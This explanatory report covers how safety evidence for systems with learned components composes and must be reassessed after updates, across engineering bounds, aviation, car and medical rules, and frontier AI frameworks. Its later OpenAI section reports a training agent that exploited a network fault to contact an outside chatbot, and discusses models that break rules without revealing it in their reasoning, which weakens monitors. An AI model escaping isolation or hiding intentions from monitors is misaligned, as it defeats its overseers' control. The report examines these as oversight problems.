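Engineers can combine failure rates without assuming independence if safety requires every contract to hold. Suppose a system is safe as long as five contracts hold, and each breaks with probability at most 0.001 in an hour. Then

P(at least one breaks) ≤ 0.001 + 0.001 + 0.001 + 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.005

This is the *union bound*. It always holds because the sum counts an hour more than once if several contracts break in it, so it never underestimates the probability. Assuming independence would lower the result only to 0.00499. If the contracts always broke together, the probability would be 0.001, so the correlated failures that undermine redundancy can't invalidate this bound.

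The components' failure probabilities can still be added up when their contracts rely on one another, as they usually do. If any contract breaks, at least one must break first, and all of them hold until then. Engineers therefore only need to know how often each component breaks its contract while its neighbours keep theirs.

If the perception model changes, they could in principle measure its new failure rate, put it into the sum and keep the other four rates, but those four might no longer be correct. A measured rate is an average over the inputs that occurred during testing, and a new perception model can change how often those inputs occur without breaking its contract. For instance, its errors might all stay within the permitted 2 metres but come close to that limit more often. Under the bound on distribution shift given earlier, a total variation distance of 0.01 could raise each of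 the other four rates from 0.001 to 0.011, and the total to 0.045, nine times the original figure.

A proof that covers every permitted input avoids this problem because it holds however often each input occurs. This is the main advantage of proving correctness over measuring it. The union bound also doesn't make demanding targets easier to test, since with five equally reliable components, each is allowed only a fifth of the failure probability allowed for the whole system.

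### Scores that travel through a pipeline

Developers of chatbots and similar systems often have test scores instead of failure rates. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes rules for combining these scores automatically. Each data set, model or tool has a machine-readable record of its safety properties, the tests behind them and the conditions in which they apply. When developers join two components, software calculates a record for the combination.

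Zhao's main example is a chatbot that looks up answers in a collection of documents. The collection has 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 0.95, and developers add 2,000 with an accuracy of 0.80. The software calculates a weighted average:

(8,000 × 0.95 + 2,000 × 0.80) / 10,000 = 0.92

This is correct for a document picked at random, but users ask about some documents more than others. If half their questions lead to the new documents, the average accuracy of the documents they rely on is only 0.875.

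Another rule assigns a group of voting models the lowest score of any member. The group can perform worse than this score, although Zhao describes the rule as conservative. Suppose three models are each right in 60% of cases, and whenever one is wrong, exactly one other is wrong too. The majority is then right in only 40% of cases. Developers would have to know how the errors overlap to write a sound rule, and the separate scores don't show this.

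A third kind of rule makes one claim depend on others. For example, the system may count as truthful only if tests have verified both its documents and its search model. This helps developers notice when the evidence for a claim is out of date. After a change, the software rechecks the changed component and everything downstream of it, and reuses all other results. That works for a one-way pipeline, but in a car a new planner also changes the inputs to the upstream perception model, so the reused perception results may no longer hold.

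The evaluation consists of a prototype and one illustrative chatbot. The chatbot's rate of factual errors rises from 2% to 5% after release, and the software restores the previous version. Zhao didn't compare any combined score with the measured safety of a complete system, so the paper demonstrates a way to organise evidence but doesn't show that the combined scores are right.

### Properties that do compose

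Some properties compose reliably even when the components are learned. The clearest example is isolation of memory and timing by partitioning. Suppose a computer repeats a 100-millisecond cycle and reserves 50 milliseconds for perception, 20 for prediction and 20 for planning. If a retrained perception model runs too slowly, the operating system interrupts it at 50 milliseconds, and the other two still get their full time. Engineers can verify this without understanding the network, by checking that the reserved times fit into the cycle and that the hardware enforces them.

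*Differential privacy* also composes, but the guarantee weakens with each computation on the same data. It limits what anyone can learn about one person from the output of a computation on many people's data. A computation is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor of *e*^ε. If developers train several models on the same records, the values of ε add up. One model with ε = 0.5 allows a factor of about 1.65, and four such models together allow *e*², or about 7.4. The developers don't have to examine the models together, but they do have to set a limit on the total ε and stop training on those records when they reach it.

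Limits on sensitivity multiply along a chain of models. If each of three models changes its output by at most ten times any change in its input, the chain can amplify an input error by at most 1,000 times. This limit holds for every input, but it may be too loose to be useful, since it allows a measurement error of 1 millimetre to move the final output by a metre.

In each of these cases, the guarantee covers every input and doesn't depend on whether a model's answers are correct. Isolating a perception model doesn't guarantee that it detects pedestrians, and a model with perfect privacy can still give bad advice.

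### What engineers must recheck after a change

The methods differ in how much evidence survives an update. The table assumes that only one thing changes at a time.

| Method | New network | New controller | New operating area | Largest system handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest assumption | Test or monitor the new outputs against the same assumption | Compute a new assumption | Check the model of motion and measure how often the monitor stops the vehicle | One taxiing aircraft with 303 possible network outputs |
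| Perception contract | Test conformance again | Prove correctness again, then retest conformance | Test conformance again and check the model of motion | A simulated drone with 12 state variables |
| Backup controller | For a new planner, measure how often the backup takes over; for a network the backup relies on, test it again | If the backup changes, repeat its proof | Check sensor errors, braking and the list of hazards | Depends on the backup and its sensors, and not on the planner's size |
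| Combined confidence | If the network is the controller, verify the system again and recalibrate | Verify the system again and recalibrate | Recalibrate the monitors and check which assumptions still apply | Two monitors on a simulated underwater vehicle with eight state variables |
| Pipeline scores | Retest the network and update everything downstream | Retest the changed part and update everything downstream | Collect new scores for the new conditions | One illustrative chatbot |
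| Isolation | Check that its time and memory still fit | Check that its time and memory still fit | Nothing, if the hardware limits still hold | Depends on the computer, and not on what the networks learned |
| Differential privacy | Add its ε to the total if it trains on the same records | Nothing, unless it uses the private records again | Nothing, unless developers train on the same records again | Depends on the budget, and not on the number of components |

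The weakest assumption and the perception contract suit a company that retrains its perception model often and rarely changes its controller, because the proof about the controller still holds after each retraining. The company still has to run the retrained model in the complete system, because the model may change which situations the vehicle encounters. If the controller is also a learned model that developers retrain every few weeks, they also have to repeat the proof.

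## What must be reassessed by rule when one learned part changes?

When a supplier replaces one learned model and leaves the interface, the hardware and all other software unchanged, what it must reassess depends on the industry. A regulator could require new evidence about the model, about the component that contains it, or about the whole aircraft, car or medical device. Most existing rules let companies reuse old evidence but still require a final check of the whole product.

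### Aircraft software

Under US rules, a change to an aircraft's design is minor only if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. Companies classify a software change with a *change impact analysis*, which traces what the change could affect. FAA guidance has long listed things for this analysis to examine, including memory and timing margins, data and control flow, inputs and outputs, partitioning, and operational characteristics.

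The list suits ordinary code, where an engineer can follow a changed line to the functions that use it. Retraining a network of the same design changes only its parameters. The program still does the same multiplications in the same order, so its memory use, timing, control flow and interface stay the same. Only the item on operational characteristics could reveal that the network now overlooks some runway lights, and engineers would have to test the network to find that out, because they can't learn it by tracing parameters.

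Aviation has schemes for approving parts in stages. DO-297, a 2005 standard for aircraft functions that share computers, describes *incremental acceptance*. A regulator can accept a hardware module, then an application that runs on it, then the assembled system on the ground, and finally its installation in the aircraft. Each acceptance counts as credit towards the next. The standard treats changing a module or application as a separate task, so a new version does not require repeating the whole process. But the credit becomes an approval only when the system is part of an aircraft.

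AC 20-148, an FAA circular from 2004, lets the developer of a reusable software component, such as an operating system, carry credit from one aircraft programme to the next. In return, the developer must tell integrators about any behaviour that could affect them, such as delays in delivering data. This disclosure is condition 2 in practice. It is feasible for an operating system because people write the software to meet documented requirements. The developer of a perception model would also have to list the regularities in its errors that some downstream model has learned to rely on.

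### Europe's proposals for learned components

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, is writing rules specifically for AI. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warned that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates. It also said that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". If so, a retrained model needs new evidence even when its code and interface are unchanged. The evidence EASA has in mind includes tests of robustness, control over which version is in use, monitoring in operation, and a clear link to the safety assessment of the aviation system.

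None of this was binding when EASA wrote the paper. EASA had published its main proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA's summary, it sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and add this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency in September as still moving towards such requirements. EASA's technical guidance was also a draft, and the agency took comments until 12 August on a third version, which adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human present.

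EASA wants the amount of evidence to match the risk. It suggests that an AI tool aviation companies use in their own work may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. A company could then replace the model inside the tool quite freely. The exemption would rarely help with onboard perception, because independently checking every output would require a second perception system that is at least as trustworthy.

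### What NASA and the National Academies recommend

*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), written for NASA, describes what evidence the US FAA might require. It distinguishes a learned *model*, which is a mathematical formula, from the *component*, which contains the model and the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs.

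They want developers to test the model during training, after training, and again after converting it into the program that will run on the aircraft. Developers should then test it inside its component, and finally inside the larger system. A network that recognises runways could pass the first two tests and fail the third because engineers had rounded its parameters to fit a small processor. It could pass the third and fail the fourth because the software that supplies its images crops them differently than in the earlier tests.

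Agogino and colleagues ask for assurance that a component contributes correctly and consistently to what the system is meant to do, and that it does not contribute to failures of the whole aircraft. An engineer could collect much of the first kind of assurance from the component and its requirements, but the second depends on the aircraft, as with Concorde's tyres and fuel tanks.

The NASA report mainly covers static models, which stop learning before they enter service. If operational data later show that a model needs changing, developers train another static model to replace it. Agogino and colleagues deliberately leave open how much evidence is sufficient for a component of a given criticality. This matters for updates because engineers who do not know how much evidence a new model needs cannot know how much of that evidence they may reuse for an updated one.

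The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains why updates are difficult by treating a learned component's training examples as its specification.

This removes the distinction between changing an implementation and changing its specification, which change rules depend on. When programmers correct an ordinary program, the specification usually stays the same, and they can check the new code against it. If they change the specification, they have to ask what else relied on the old one. A team that retrains a detector with 10,000 new pictures of cyclists changes both the examples that define correct behaviour and the model that is supposed to follow them, so it has no fixed reference for checking the model alone.

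A component's accuracy target also depends on the rest of the system. According to the National Academies, designers choose it by weighing the cost of collecting data against the resulting errors and the cost of dealing with those errors elsewhere in the system. Suppose a planner leaves so much room that the perception model is allowed to miss 2% of parked bicycles at long range. If engineers later make the planner less cautious, the unchanged perception model may no longer be good enough.

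The National Academies also expect learned systems to change often. Cars and many other machines work in an *open world*, where they will meet things that did not exist when developers collected the training data. The report therefore calls for a continuous loop of updates. When a new kind of vehicle appears, developers collect examples, retrain perception to recognise it, and modify the planner to behave appropriately around it, so the update covers two components from the start.

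A single retraining also affects more than the detector. The report recommends that each learned component give calibrated uncertainty estimates and have its own *novelty detector*, which raises an alarm when an input is too unfamiliar to process reliably. After retraining, engineers would have to measure both again, and they should do so separately for each driving scenario. A separate verification team should collect its own test data.

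Novelty detection works only if the training data vary in the same ways as future surprises, and nobody can check this before release. The National Academies conclude that today's learned components are not good enough for safety-critical use, partly because the statistics behind their training give rare events too little weight. A rule that allowed a component's certificate to be reused unchanged in a new system would rely on a certificate that, on this account, nobody can yet properly issue.

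### Cars

ISO 26262 lets a supplier develop a part before knowing which car will use it. The standard calls such a part a *safety element out of context*. The supplier writes down assumptions about the car, such as how quickly the brakes respond, and derives the part's safety requirements from them. The carmaker must then check that the assumptions hold for its car. If they don't, someone has to analyse the difference and change the part or the car. A new version of the part also has to be analysed, because the standard requires an impact analysis before any change.

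This rule is the closest existing one to the contracts in the first section, and it works only as well as its list of assumptions. A supplier of a camera model can write down the camera's height and the range of light levels, but would find it much harder to write down that the training data came from cars that kept two seconds behind the vehicle in front.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case, which the National Academies describe as evolving. If a claim about pedestrians relies on tests of the old perception model, those tests no longer support the claim once the model is replaced, and the developer must find new support or drop the claim. A well-organised safety case makes these dependencies easy to find if its authors knew about them.

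Where UN vehicle rules apply, Regulation No. 156 requires carmakers to have an audited process for managing software updates. For each update, they must identify how the updated system depends on other systems, and check whether the update affects any system that regulators have approved or that the car needs for safe operation. Showing that the interface is unchanged is therefore not enough. But the regulation covers all vehicle software and gives no method for finding a dependency that exists only in the parameters of a neighbouring model.

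In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles and do not need government approval before selling them. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can investigate defects and require recalls, and a recall can consist entirely of new software.

In December 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because their software could let them drive past stopped school buses. Waymo had already installed revised software by 17 November, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after that date, based on evidence from school buses on public roads. The fault could have been in one learned model, in hand-written rules, or in how several parts worked together, so the case is not evidence that one model's update upset another. It does show that a company can believe it has fixed a fault, update its whole fleet,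 and still see the behaviour again.

### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators have tried to avoid a new review for every retraining. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their expected effects.

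The FDA wants a manufacturer's plan to explain how one change affects another and what all the changes do together, as well as what each does by itself. For a device with several functions, the plan should also cover the effects on the other software and on the hardware.

Small losses from successive updates can add up. Suppose a program detects 95% of tumours, and its plan allows any retrained version whose detection rate is at most one percentage point below the previous version's. Five updates could each pass this test and leave the program detecting 90%. Comparing every version with the original as well would prevent this. But it would not reveal how two changes introduced together interact, like those that may have made GPT-4o more prone to flattery, so manufacturers also need to test the combined version.

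Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system similarly needs a new conformity assessment (a check that it meets the Act's requirements) after a *substantial modification*. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines this as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count.

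A retrained model behind the same interface usually has the same purpose, so the question is whether the retraining affects compliance. The requirements include accuracy and robustness, and the provider can hardly know whether these have changed without testing the system. Even deciding that no new assessment is necessary therefore requires some reassessment. For aircraft and cars, the Act works through each industry's own laws, so EASA has to turn the Act's requirements into aviation rules.

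The rules differ less than their vocabularies suggest:

| Rule | Who first judges what a change affects | Where the last check takes place |
|---|---|---|
| US aircraft design rules | The company making the change | The aircraft |
| ISO 26262, for parts built out of context | The supplier, then the carmaker | The car |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | The carmaker, using an audited process | The car and its approved systems |
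| FDA change control plan | The manufacturer, within limits the FDA has authorised | The medical device |
| EU AI Act | The provider | The high-risk AI system |

In every row, the developer decides first how far the effects of a change extend. This is reasonable because the developer knows the system best, but it is also the weak point for learned components. A developer who assumes that only correctly formatted data passes through an unchanged interface will write a short impact analysis, and may satisfy the rule without finding the shift in a downstream model's inputs.

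### Does a frontier developer's safety case cover the system?

Companies that build the most capable general AI models also write safety arguments. Each argument has to be about something specific, and that subject varies in OpenAI's 2026 documents.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices meet new laws in California and the EU. Under the framework, the company justifies in writing why each model's most serious risks are acceptable and includes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification might fail. For models under the EU AI Act, it updates its report on the model if something has materially undermined that justification. The framework's examples are further training that materially changes the model's abilities, a new use or integration into OpenAI's systems that materially raises the risk, and a serious incident.

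A new integration is a sensible reason to reassess, because gaining tools can make a model more dangerous even if its parameters don't change. In the framework, OpenAI also treats a single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, partly because better software around the model may draw out more.

The framework also lets OpenAI skip or reduce some reassessments. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. It may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated version. This is practical for a company that updates its models often, but comparing one model with another does not cover the software that other companies have built around the old version.

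In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation at an earlier stage, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

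In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the stages a model passes through from training to public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, gives a detailed account. The stages are research, internal use and external release, and a model can move to the next one only after a review of both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI had already considered the two together in its 2025 *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, under which an internal group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards before recommending whether to deploy it.

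The stages matter because the model's surroundings change even if the model does not. During research, the model is isolated from the internet. Once employees use it for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and relies less on isolation from then on. Before this change, it tests the model's behaviour, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work inside the company. This is much closer to examining a component in its context than to giving the model a single certificate that covers every use.

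OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can limit the harm. They include the model's own good behaviour, isolation, filters that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. On 20 September, an agent in training found a fault in the network's settings and sent a question to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but the job ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. Monitoring had caught a failure of isolation, as the design intended.

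However, a new model can weaken two of these layers at once. Monitoring is easier when a model writes down its intentions as it reasons. If an update makes the model more likely to break rules and less likely to write about doing so, the model's own restraint weakens and the monitor becomes less effective, even though nobody has changed the monitor itself, so Condition 4 fails. OpenAI tests for this by measuring how easy a model is to monitor, both during training and before release.

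These documents cover OpenAI's models and the company's own safeguards, but they are not a safety case for a system that a customer assembles. The hospital whose two agents could together publish a patient's record cannot show that no record will leak by combining two reports on the underlying models. It has to write that argument itself and reassess it when OpenAI replaces a model.

### Is full reassessment worth the delay?

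Reassessing the whole product after every change is often not the safest policy, because the delay can do harm. If a retrained model detects cyclists better at dusk, every month of testing keeps the old model on the road.

A rough calculation makes the choice clearer. Suppose an update would prevent *b* serious injuries a month, and full reassessment delays it by *d* months. The delay costs *b* × *d* injuries. Suppose also that with probability *q* the update contains a serious fault that only the full reassessment would find, and that this fault would cause *h* injuries before anyone corrected it. Full reassessment prevents more harm than it causes if

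*q* × *h* > *b* × *d*

If the update prevents two injuries a month and testing takes three months, six injuries that the update would have prevented will occur during the delay. With a 5% chance of a hidden fault, waiting is justified only if the fault would cause more than 120 injuries. If testing takes two weeks, the threshold falls to about 20. Faster testing is therefore very valuable, and so is staged release, which reduces *h*.

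The calculation also shows where shortcuts are dangerous. A faulty update can reach a whole fleet overnight, so *h* may be very large. Developers know *q* least well for the rare failures that matter most. And *b* is only a forecast, and the school-bus case suggests that such forecasts can be too optimistic.

Companies can often avoid the choice by withdrawing the dangerous function while they test the repair. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it had also paused its largest planned training run in August to strengthen its safeguards. A pause takes time and money, but the old fault harms nobody in the meantime, so *b* × *d* is close to zero and the case for a full reassessment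 becomes much stronger.

That option suits a training run or a hands-free driving feature. It is less suitable for a medical program that finds tumours doctors would otherwise miss, because switching it off harms patients too. For such a program, a plan that the regulator has approved in advance is probably the better compromise, as long as the manufacturer tests each new version in the complete device and keeps the old version ready to restore.
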